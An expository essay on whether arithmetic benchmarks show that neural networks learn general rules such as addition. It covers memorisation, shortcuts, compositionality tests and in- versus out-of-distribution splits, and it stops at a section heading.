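# Do arithmetic datasets test whether machines learn general concepts?

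## Why arithmetic is used to test what machines learn

An arithmetic dataset is a collection of calculation problems with correct answers, which researchers use to train computer systems, test them, or both. Some datasets contain only sums such as 289+173. Others present the numbers in pictures or in short stories that end in a question.

Researchers who test machines on arithmetic are usually interested in more than arithmetic. A child who has learned addition can add two numbers she has never seen before. Researchers want to know whether a machine that gets sums right has gained a similar ability or has only picked up patterns that fit its training examples. Here, a concept is a general capacity, such as addition, that applies to new cases. A rule is a procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input, such as the column addition taught in school.

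### The machine-learning vocabulary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm runs the network on a set of examples, the training set, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. Nobody writes the rule for adding into the network. Researchers measure how well the network does on a test set, which normally contains problems that were not in the training set.

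Neural networks process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a single character, as in many small arithmetic experiments, or a longer chunk such as a word or several digits. Most current text systems use a type of neural network called a transformer, which can draw on information from the other tokens in a sequence when it processes each one. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Since the correct continuation of "289+173=" is 462, the same training method can also teach a network to produce sums. Developers of large language models first train them on very large amounts of general text, a stage called pretraining.

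A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on examples that include these steps. The example for 128+367 shows a 5 with a carry of 1, then a 9 with no carry, then a 4, and finally the answer, 495.

The usual way of marking is exact match, which counts an answer only if every digit is right. For 289+173, which is 462, the answers 463 and 7 both score zero. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found exact matching in 81.3% of them. When a model writes several lines of working, the marker first has to find the answer. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) follows a typical procedure, using a search pattern to pick out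 the last number in the text and comparing that number with the correct one.

Counting an answer as correct only when every character is right is a strict standard. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tested a small network on the same sums in two ways. Given the correct preceding characters, the network predicted the next one correctly 85% of the time, but only 44% of its complete answers were right.

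### A sum worked by columns

Column addition starts at the right. In 289+173 the units are 9 and 3, which make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The tens are 8 and 7, which make 16 with the carry, so one writes 6 and carries 1. The hundreds are 2 and 1, which make 4 with the carry.

| Column | Digits | Incoming carry | Total | Output digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9, 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
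| Tens | 8, 7 | 1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each row of the table is one application of the local digit rule, the step that turns two digits and an incoming carry into an output digit and an outgoing carry. Shintani writes it as

$$(d_a, d_b, c_{in}) \rightarrow (d_{out}, c_{out})$$

In each column, the two digits and the incoming carry are added together. The output digit is the last digit of the total, and the outgoing carry is 1 if the total reaches 10 and 0 otherwise. With ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, there are only 200 cases, all of which occur among the sums of two-digit numbers. Anyone who knows these cases and can work through the columns from right to left, passing the carry along, can add numbers of any length. The procedure matters as much as the cases, because a learner could get every case right and still fail to match the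 right digits or handle a column it has never had to fill.

Carrying also makes addition more than a column-by-column lookup. The units digit of the answer depends on two digits, while the leading digit can depend on all of them, as in 999+1. A language model that writes from left to right must write the 4 in 462 before it has written anything about the columns that determine whether that digit should be a 4 or a 3. Lee and colleagues found that small networks learned addition from far fewer examples when the answers in the training set were written in reverse, units first.

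A network that adds correctly may not be using the school method. The order in which networks learn the digits differs between experiments. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), networks learned the units digit much faster than the others, as one would expect if they build up from the right. The networks in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) learned the most significant digit first and worked down. The order probably depends on the details of the training. A test of whether a system has the concept of addition should therefore require correct answers across the whole range of sums, but not a particular method.

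### What arithmetic offers a test designer

Most concepts have unclear boundaries. Competent speakers can disagree over whether a beanbag is a chair, so a machine that sides with the minority has not obviously made a mistake. But everyone who can add agrees on 289+173. Shintani calls addition "exact, synthetic, and exhaustively generable", meaning that the answers are beyond dispute and a program can write the problems, including every possible one for small numbers.

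Networks need many problems to learn from, so it matters that the problems are easy to produce. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, built a set of school mathematics questions with two million training questions and 100,000 test questions for each type of problem. They decided against paying people to write the questions because human-written questions are hard to collect and check at that scale.

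Generating good problems still takes some care. A random arithmetic expression often equals zero or a huge number, so for most question types Saxton and colleagues chose the answer first and worked backwards to a question. Random sampling also produces very few of the easiest sums for training, since two numbers drawn at random from those below 1,000 both have a single digit only about once in ten thousand draws. Lee and colleagues corrected for this by hand. Their typical training set of 10,000 sums contained all 100 one-digit additions, 900 two-digit ones and 9,000 three-digit ones, with roughly equal numbers of sums needing zero, one, two or three carries.

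A designer can also change one property of an arithmetic problem while keeping the others fixed. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark that presents multiplication problems as text, images and audio, and varies the length of the numbers separately from how many of their digits are zero. If accuracy drops when only the length has changed, length is the likely cause. Designers can rarely isolate one property this way in reading passages and exam questions, because a harder passage tends to be longer, use rarer words and be more complicated all at once.

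In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) propose measuring the difficulty of an expression from its structure. They draw the expression as a circuit, in which numbers flow along connections into gates that add or multiply. The circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the result. For example, (3+2)×4 has size 4 and depth 2. A researcher can then train a network on shallow circuits, test it on deep ones, and state exactly how much deeper the test circuits are.

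For testing concepts, the most relevant advantage of arithmetic is that the correct answers to new cases are known beforehand. If a network has learned only from two-digit sums, we still know what it should answer for three-digit sums, because addition, in the words of Saxton and colleagues, "obeys the same rules everywhere". People routinely extend what they have learned in this way. *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this as its model of human learning, in that someone who has mastered an operator on small numbers can apply it to large ones. Its dataset of handwritten arithmetic, HINT, tests whether machines can do the same.

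### Three kinds of dataset

The simplest arithmetic datasets contain only bare sums, and the learner is a small network trained from scratch, with parameters that start at random values. Lee and colleagues used a transformer with 10.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which read and wrote single characters. They tested the networks on randomly chosen pairs of numbers that were not in the training set. The networks did well on numbers of the lengths they had trained on and badly on longer ones. They also struggled with a length that the researchers had left out of the middle of the training range. Lee and colleagues concluded that the networks had done more than memorise, but had learned a mapping tied to particular lengths rather than a flexible procedure. They could say this with some confidence because they knew every example in the training data.

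Other datasets show the numbers as images. *Machine Number Sense* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents puzzles of three panels, each containing numbers inside geometric shapes. In one puzzle, the panels represent 54+22=76, 67+9=76 and 17+?=76, so the answer is 59. The panels show no plus signs, so the solver has to read the digits, notice which numbers belong together, work out that the relation is addition, and then calculate. The best neural network of the time got 25% of the puzzles right, while people got 78%. A simple search program that tried combinations of operations got 52%, but it received the numbers as symbols and did not have to read them from the images.

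The 25% figure doesn't show how bad the networks were at arithmetic, because a misread 7 counts the same as a wrong subtraction. The search program and the human participants did worse as the panels contained more numbers, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed beyond the two-number puzzles. This hints that the networks weren't really carrying out the longer calculations, which should have been harder.

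The remaining kind of dataset consists of word problems for pretrained language models. The best-known is GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It has about 8,500 problems written by people, 1,000 of them in the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and all were meant to be solvable by a bright middle-school pupil. Bean and colleagues point out that a model needs reading comprehension, logical reasoning and calculation to do well on these problems, and that the score does not show which of the three failed when an answer is wrong.

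Pretraining adds a different difficulty, because the problems are public and a model may have seen them, answers included, in its training text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a statistical check for memorised text to four small open models and flagged between 21% and 78% of the GSM8K items, depending on the model. This is evidence that the models had seen those items, but it does not show that their scores were inflated. GSM1k is a better test of inflation, since it consists of 1,000 new problems written to match GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of answer. According to the summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, while the leading model families showed little or no gap. Memorisation had therefore inflated some scores, but it does not explain most of what the models could do.

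Three systems could each score 80% on a different kind of arithmetic dataset and still differ greatly in how well they add. On bare sums, the score would mean that the network learned, from a known list of examples, to get four in five new sums right. On images, a system that adds perfectly but misreads one number in ten would score about 80% if each puzzle had two numbers (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). On word problems, a model could score 80% by remembering a fifth of the answers and solving three quarters of the rest.

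### What a score would have to show

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. The issue is construct validity, the extent to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure.

For arithmetic one can say fairly exactly what the claim amounts to. Ito and colleagues give a formal condition. Let $M$ be the trained model and $T$ the true function, here the one that takes two numbers to their sum. Let $D_{\text{test}}$ be the population from which the test problems come. The model generalises if

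$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}[M(x) = T(x)] > 1 - \varepsilon$$

The probability of a right answer on a test problem must be within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of 1. Every basic element and operation in the test must also have occurred in training, since it would be unfair to test a network on, for example, a digit that was missing from its training data.

A single test checks this inequality for only one pairing of training set and test set. Ito and colleagues also define a strong form, in which the inequality holds for every fair pairing, which is much closer to what people mean when they say a machine has learned addition. A good result on one test can fall far short of the strong form. Shintani trained a small network on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, so that the training set included each of the 200 local digit cases, and the network got 92% of those sums right. He then tested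 it on the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, such as 049+007 instead of 49+07. Accuracy fell to 0.08%, so the 92%, though measured correctly, was poor evidence that the network had learned addition.

What, then, would have to be true for a score to show that a system has learned the general concept? Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, lists the statistical conditions that machine-learning researchers already recognise. The items must be a representative sample, they must be independent of the system under test, and there must be enough of them. Applied to arithmetic, and with what the three kinds of dataset add, the requirements come to this:

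1. The test problems represent the whole range of cases that the concept covers, including sums unlike those in the training set.
2. The system has not met the problems or their answers before.
3. Reading, recognising symbols and producing the right format neither cause the failures nor supply the successes.
4. No procedure that falls short of the rule would have earned the same score.

A researcher who trains a network from scratch on bare sums can guarantee the second condition and come close to meeting the third. For a pretrained language model, both need separate evidence, such as GSM1k provides. The first is a matter of design, and a researcher who can generate any sum has little reason to neglect it. The fourth is harder to meet because it depends on every other procedure the network might have learned from the same examples, and nobody has a list of those procedures.

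## Memorised cases, shortcuts and rules

A learner that gets a set of sums right may have memorised the answers, found a shortcut or learned the rule. A single score often doesn't show which, but the three lead to different mistakes on new sums.

### Three ways to be right

Stored cases work like a table with an answer beside each sum. A neural network can spread the same information over its parameters, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a "distributed lookup table". Stored cases don't help with sums that are missing from the table. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. A table of 3,830 such sums gave the right answer for less than 0.9% of the other 8,939, no better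 than guessing at random among the 113 possible answers.

A shortcut gives right answers on the training examples and on others like them, but not on all valid inputs. One simple shortcut is to add each column and ignore the carries. This correctly gives 99 for 42+57, but it gives 95 for 47+58 when the answer is 105. About 30% of two-digit sums need no carrying, and the shortcut would score 100% on a dataset containing only those. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a trained network that behaved as if it had a shortcut. It solved single-digit problems it had never seen, such as 5+7, without error, but got no additions right when the numbers could go up to 19 and at least one was above 9.

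A rule works for every valid input, but a learner that uses one still has to remember some facts. Column addition, for example, requires knowing that 2+7 is 9. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, call such facts "unit rules". They count a learner as reasoning by rules if it needs only a finite set of unit rules, which a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. Column addition needs the 200 cases of the local digit rule, whereas a learner that knows 42+57 only because it has seen that sum needs a separate fact for every pair of numbers.

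As numbers get longer, there are soon too many pairs to memorise. There are $9 \times 10^{19}$ numbers with 20 digits, which make about $10^{40}$ ordered pairs. A trillion stored sums would cover roughly one pair in $10^{28}$. A learner that does well at adding random pairs of 20-digit numbers therefore can't be relying on stored sums alone. It may still be using a shortcut, because a shortcut is also a procedure that can produce answers for any number of sums.

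### What philosophers have asked of a concept

Philosophers were debating what it takes to have a general ability long before transformers existed. The best-known contribution to the debate about neural networks is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that the mind could not be a network of the kind then popular. They based this on several related features of human thought, including systematicity and productivity.

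Systematicity means that anyone who has certain abilities also has related ones. An English speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might well be able to say only one of these, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. The equivalent test for sums is to train a learner on 37+58 and 42+19 and then ask for 58+37 and 37+19.

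One objection is that people aren't fully systematic either. Most of us can recite the alphabet forwards but stumble over it backwards. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accept that people learn vocabulary item by item, and single-digit sums may be similar, since a child can know 5+5 before 7+8. A fair test would look for systematicity in how a learner combines such facts, not in which facts it knows.

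A model can also pass an arithmetic test without doing arithmetic. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lin and Wu, 2024) reports that transformers that had seen a sum in one order could answer it in another. The dataset also includes an invented operation whose results are assigned at random but stay the same when the inputs are reordered. Because no calculation can produce these results, a model can get them right only by recalling a stored answer and disregarding the order. It could answer 37+58 in the same way, by recalling the answer to 58+37.

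Productivity is the ability to handle unlimited new cases with finite knowledge. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is addition, where knowing the rule "supports an unbounded number of sums". To test for it, one can train a learner on short numbers and then give it longer ones. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had objected that people soon lose track of sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which suggests that human abilities are limited. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the limit lies in memory and attention rather than in knowledge, because people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This is persuasive for sums, since few people could add two 20-digit numbers in their heads but most could do it on paper. A learner that fails on long numbers should therefore be allowed to write out its working before one concludes that it lacks the rule.

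Success on longer inputs does not prove that a model has learned general rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) points out that productivity, the ability to handle an unlimited number of inputs, doesn't entail systematic rules. A learner that has noticed only that adding 0 changes nothing could answer infinitely many sums without being able to add other numbers.

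The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related condition in 1982, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*, for a reasonable range of other things and properties. Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing how minds work, whereas Evans was stating a requirement for having such a thought at all. To apply this to arithmetic, one could train a model on data where 37 appears only in additions, along with many subtractions of other numbers, and then ask it for 90−37.

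It is hard to decide what range is reasonable. For example, someone who understands division and the number 0 cannot work out 7÷0, because it has no answer. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Even the strong version gives only a necessary condition. A pocket calculator would pass the arithmetic test, because it will combine any operation with any number that fits on its screen.

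### Removing a block of sums

Hu and colleagues tested whether a network relies on similar cases or on a rule by removing cases similar to the test problems from its training set. A network that relies on those cases should then fail, while one that has learned the rule should do about as well as before.

They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, further on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When the training set was a random 70% of the roughly 10,000 pairs, the model got all the others right. They then removed only a block of 441 pairs, those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. This left more than 95% of all pairs for training, but the model did well only near the edges of the block and failed in the middle. The same failure appeared wherever they placed the block, and in four other tasks. It disappeared when they halved the sides of the block, presumably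 because every missing sum then had a close neighbour in the training set.

Training the network to write out its column-by-column working changed the shape of the hole. It now got 42+43 right but failed on 47+48, where the tens column is 4+4+1. Hu and colleagues took this as further evidence that it had no rule, but the result is weaker than it looks. Every pair of numbers below 100 with a 4 or a 5 in both tens places lies inside the block. Removing the block therefore removed all examples of four of the 200 local digit cases, namely 4+4, 4+5, 5+4 and 5+5 with an incoming carry. A learner with the column procedure and an incomplete table would also fail on 47+48. (A child would probably manage, because she knows that a carry of 1 just means one more.)

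They concluded that transformers reason from cases, but their results with larger models are more mixed. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period, learned addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. It got 97.5% of the sums right in a large block left out of training, against almost 100% when the training and test sums were split at random. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, showed no obvious drop in accuracy on the missing block in base 9 until the researchers replaced the digits with the letters A to I. Pretraining had apparently given it something useful that was tied to the familiar digits.

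In the second half of the study, the researchers tried to teach the rule directly. They put a short program for column addition in the input and trained the models to restate each line before carrying it out. After training on numbers of one to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it had learned only from worked examples. GPT-3.5 needed 100 training examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums. The remaining errors came from slips in the basic steps, such as removing two digits from a list instead of one, and not from choosing the wrong step. Leaving the program out of the input made little difference, but leaving out the restating lowered accuracy a lot. So the benefit seems to have come more from repeating the rule at every step than from reading it at the start.

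*Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 88 tasks. Models first trained to follow rules on 76 of the tasks then learned the other 12 better than models without that training, when tested on inputs longer than those in the training data.

These models are all old now, and later work suggests that the holes occur in particular networks, not in transformers in general. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the block test on modular addition and on a simple formula. An ordinary transformer with about a billion parameters scored close to zero in the middle of the block. A modified transformer with built-in sine and cosine functions showed no obvious hole. These functions repeat at regular intervals, as remainders and final digits do, so the design was already suited to this kind of problem.

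Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a test in which relying on similar cases is certain to fail. A small transformer had to predict successive rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible patterns of three cells. Since changing any one cell flips the answer, the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. The network's only clue was that a wrong guess caused errors in later rows, where it did receive corrections. It found the missing answer in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns it had failed to learn at first. Transformers can therefore work out a missing part of a rule, though not reliably, and in this case only with indirect evidence of the missing answer.

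### Taking compositional ability apart

A network that copes with new combinations might still fail on longer inputs, or the reverse. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, argue that researchers kept disagreeing about whether networks are compositional (able to build the meaning of a whole from its parts) because they were testing different things. They separate five:

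- Systematicity: recombining known parts in new ways.
- Productivity: handling inputs longer than any in training.
- Substitutivity: giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a part.
- Localism: working out the smaller parts first, so that 14−(2+3) comes out the same as 14−5.
- Overgeneralisation: applying a rule even to its exceptions, as children do when they say "goed".

They also point out that any network that answers a new question correctly must be recombining some parts by some rule. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts and which rule than whether the network is systematic.

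Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, applied the first three tests to short symbolic problems. They arranged ten types of problem in a "skill tree", in which harder types combine the skills of easier ones, trained the language model T5 on some types and tested it on others. These are results for the largest version:

| Problems in training | Problem in the test | Correct |
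|---|---|---|
| A=1+2, A=? and A=1, B=2, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | 51.7% |
| A=1+2, B=2+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4, C=? | 100% |
| Adding, looking up and copying, separately | A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | 27.5% |
| A=1+2, B=A+3, B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4, C=? | 60.6% |

The model had learned the training problems almost perfectly, and new variable names made hardly any difference, but combining skills was harder. Its 100% score on a longer problem is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to ignore an extra equation that was irrelevant to the answer. Extra length lowered the score when each line depended on the one before.

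Kudo and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic in one of the combination tests with operations on strings, such as joining 12 and 34 to make 1234. The largest model's accuracy rose from 36% to 87%. It could evidently handle much of the problem's structure, but had more trouble producing numbers it could not copy from the text. Training it to write intermediate steps didn't help.

*Assign and Add* (2026) reports a much better result on similar problems. A small model got over 98% of test problems right, including over 99% on sets of combinations kept out of training. This required training on about a quarter of all possible pairs of numbers. The two studies are compatible because the training data in *Assign and Add* included problems that combined variables with addition, and only particular combinations were new, whereas T5 had to combine the skills for the first time in the test.

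### A learner that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose that a learner decides whether a carry reaches a column by checking only the four columns to its right, and assumes that there is no carry if the digits in each of them add up to 9. It would get 99.9% of random 20-digit sums right and fail only when a carry has to travel more than four columns. In 45,555+54,445, the digits in the units column add up to 10 and those in every other column add up to 9, so the carry from the units runs through four more columns and produces 100,000. The learner would miss the leading 1 and answer 00,000.

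Such cases are rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 make 10 or more and start a carry, and 10 make exactly 9 and pass one along. A 20-digit sum has 16 places where a carry could start and then run through four columns, so the learner fails on about

$$16 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.00072$$

or 0.07% of random sums. It can't have stored the answers, and it doesn't have the rule, since a rule has to work for every valid input. It has a shortcut, though a very good one. It would pass a test with the numbers swapped or newly combined, and it would get about 96% of random 1,000-digit sums right. On a test made up entirely of long carries it would score zero.

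*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes machines that learned to add binary numbers. Those trained on inputs of up to 10 symbols scored between 72% and 83% on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols, and their errors increased towards the higher digits. When the training inputs had up to 20 symbols, scores rose to between 97% and 99%. The paper calls the first group's rule a "quus", after an operation invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke that matches addition up to a point and then differs from it.

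A person who loses track of long carries would also get 99.9%, and we would normally say that she can add. Her mistakes go away when she has paper and time, whereas the learner that checks four columns would make the same mistake however long it had. This distinction is harder to make for a network that gives its answer in one go. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that adding memory to a network also changes its connections, which are its program. For such a network, there may be no real difference between having the rule but too little memory and having a shortcut.

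## In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

A system's score on an arithmetic test depends partly on how the tester chose the sums. The learner that checks only four columns for a carry, for example, gets almost all random sums right but fails every sum with a long carry. To interpret a score, one has to know how the test problems relate to the training problems.

### Two distributions and one function

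Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the probability of drawing problem $x$ for training, $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it for the test, and $T(x)$ the correct answer. In an in-distribution test,

$$p_{\text{test}}(x) = p_{\text{train}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

In an out-of-distribution test, the two probabilities differ for some problems while $T$ stays the same. The usual in-distribution test is a random hold-out, in which the researcher sets aside a random part of the problems, often 20%, and trains the network on the rest.

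Several other things can change between training and testing. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments on how language systems generalise. They split the distribution of problems $x$ and answers $y$ into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In arithmetic, $p(y \mid x)$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other answer. A covariate shift changes only $p(x)$, the choice of problems, while a label shift changes only $p(y \mid x)$, the answers, and a full shift changes both. For example, 7+5 is 12 in ordinary notation but 13 in base 9. A network trained on ordinary sums and tested in base 9 would fail, but nothing in its input would have indicated that the answers had changed. Adding the words "in base 9" to the problem changes the input, which makes this a covariate shift. A test of whether a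 network has learned addition needs a covariate shift, since the function has to stay fixed.

Some covariate shifts only change how often familiar problems occur. *Shattered Compositionality* trained small networks to add numbers drawn at random from 0 to 999. One test set that it describes as out-of-distribution contains only three-digit numbers with the same first two digits, such as 342+347. When there are two numbers to add, 9,000 of the million possible pairs are of this kind. These pairs would be rare in training, but any of them could appear.

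Other shifts introduce problems that could not have occurred in training at all, so that $p_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$. The difference matters for what an ordinary test can reveal. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network answers $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,c(x)$$

If only the frequencies of different types of sum change, the new score is an average of the same values of $c(x)$ with different weights. A researcher with enough in-distribution results could sort them by type of sum and predict that score. But in-distribution results contain no direct information about $c(x)$ for problems that were excluded from training.

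### What counts as inside the training range

Interpolation means answering new problems inside the range covered in training, and extrapolation means answering problems outside it. One might expect in-distribution tests to require interpolation and out-of-distribution tests to require extrapolation, but the two distinctions don't line up. Suppose a network has trained on random pairs of numbers from 0 to 99:

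| Test problems | Possible in training? | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| New random pairs from 0 to 99 | Yes, just as often | In-distribution, interpolation |
| Only pairs that carry in both columns | Yes, about a quarter of the time | Out-of-distribution, interpolation |
| Pairs from 40 to 60, after removing that block from training | No | Out-of-distribution, interpolation |
| Pairs of three-digit numbers | No | Out-of-distribution, extrapolation |

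In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 failed on the removed block. Training examples surrounded that block, so a network can fail badly without having to extrapolate.

There is also a more basic objection to the idea of a training range. A common definition uses the convex hull, which for points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation and a point outside it as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that when each example consists of more than about 100 numbers, new examples almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the hull approaches 1 if

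$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 0 if $N$ is smaller. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples. The underlying reason, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also gives, is that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains over 99% of its volume.

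Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real images. They used random projection to reduce each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits to a few numbers. With 10 numbers, 83% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 12% did, and with 30, none did. Since networks classify such images very well, they concluded that lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a network will succeed.

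The result is even more extreme for sums, because under a simple encoding no sum can lie in the hull of the others. Each digit can be fed to a network as nine 0s and a single 1, whose position shows which digit it is. The four digits of a two-digit sum then become a list of 40 zeros and ones. A point in the hull is a weighted average of training examples, and an average of zeros and ones is exactly 0 or 1 only if all the values that contribute to it are the same. The sum 37+58 would therefore count as extrapolation even for a network trained on every other two-digit sum.

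In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that one should look at how the network represents the data. The activity in the last hidden layer of typical networks could be described with few dimensions, and most test examples did lie inside the hull in that reduced space. But Bonnasse-Gahot agreed that being inside the hull doesn't seem to determine success.

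The objection rules out defining the range by the raw input, but a designer can still define it by a property of the problem. If we describe 37+58 by the sizes of its two numbers, it lies in the middle of the training range. Hupkes and colleagues define test splits this way, choosing a property such as length and a rule that uses it to assign examples to training or testing. "Extrapolation" then means extrapolation in the chosen property, such as the number of digits or terms. That property may not be what makes a problem unfamiliar to the network.

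### The DeepMind Mathematics dataset

The DeepMind Mathematics dataset, by Saxton and colleagues, was an early one with separate tests for interpolation and extrapolation. Its generated questions cover arithmetic, algebra, calculus, probability and other topics, based mainly on a school curriculum for pupils up to 16. Every question type has an interpolation test, and 15 extrapolation tests each take one question type beyond its training range, for example with larger numbers, more numbers to add or longer lists to sort. HINT's five test subsets similarly vary the length of an expression and the size of its numbers.

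With two million training questions of each type, some test questions would inevitably also appear in training. Saxton and colleagues limited this overlap by generating test questions so that no particular question had a probability above $10^{-8}$. On average, at most $10^{-8} \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 2\%$ of the test questions could therefore have appeared in training. The corresponding limit for training questions varied, typically from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-10}$, so very simple questions made up a larger share of the training set than of even the interpolation tests.

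The best network, a transformer with 30 million parameters, got 76% on the interpolation tests and 50% on the extrapolation tests. The best of the older recurrent networks, which read a question one character at a time, scored between 53% and 58% on interpolation and between 38% and 43% on extrapolation. The transformer's 26-point gap reflects a difference in topics as well as the change of range, because the interpolation average includes prime numbers and factorisation, which were among the hardest topics for the networks and have no extrapolation tests.

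The networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers than they had trained on, but failed completely when there were more numbers to add. A single extrapolation score for addition would not show this difference, so the results for particular question types are more informative.

The networks also failed inside the training range. When asked to add a row of ones, both the transformer and a recurrent network were right for up to six ones, answered 6 for seven ones, and were wrong for longer rows. Yet their training data included sums of up to ten numbers, and they could add seven assorted numbers such as −34, 53 and −936. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but suggested that the networks calculate partial sums and use the differences between the numbers to keep track of the numbers, which would fail when all the numbers are the same. A row of seven ones is within the training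 range for both the size of the numbers and how many there are, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

Saxton and colleagues also gave the transformer 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, and it got 14 right. Hupkes and colleagues classify shifts by the source of the data as well, and this shift is from generated training data to natural test data. The exam questions differ from the training questions in both wording and mathematics, so it is hard to tell which caused a wrong answer. Researchers can vary the two separately when all the data are generated, but only 11% of the experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed used fully generated data.

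### Why a random hold-out is a weak test

Shintani's experiments with two-digit addition show how little a random hold-out may require of a learner. There are 10,000 such sums, counting 37+58 and 58+37 separately, and together they contain all 200 cases of the local digit rule. Shintani compared several ways of dividing them into training and test sets. The learner was a simple baseline program, not a network. It collects the local digit cases that occur in the training sums and recombines them to answer the test sums. A second version also uses the fact that swapping the two numbers leaves the answer unchanged.

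| Split | Baseline | Baseline with swapping | What is missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80/20 hold-out | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| Units pair | 0% | 85.0% | Some combinations of units digits |
| Tens and carry | 0% | 70.1% | Some combinations of tens digits and carry |
| Carry chain | 0% | 0% | Carries that continue through several columns |
| Order of the numbers | 9.1% | 100% | The same sums in the opposite order |

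The score on the random hold-out is perfect because the test set contains new sums but no new local cases. Even the rarest local cases, those with an incoming carry, each occur in 45 of the 10,000 sums. The probability that a random split puts all 45 into the 20% set aside for testing is about $0.2^{45}$, or less than 1 in $10^{31}$. Shintani concludes that once the training data cover all the local cases, an informative test has to withhold something structured.

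In each split the baseline's accuracy equals its coverage, so it fails exactly where a local case is missing. In the carry-chain split, missing cases are unavoidable. In a two-digit sum, a carry can pass through a column only if both columns carry. Removing all such sums from training also removes the 55 local cases in which a column both receives and produces a carry. A learner with a flawless column procedure would still have to guess the answers to those cases. A score of zero on this split can therefore mean that the learner can't infer the missing cases, rather than that it can't combine the ones it knows.

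### Four stages of failure on three-digit sums

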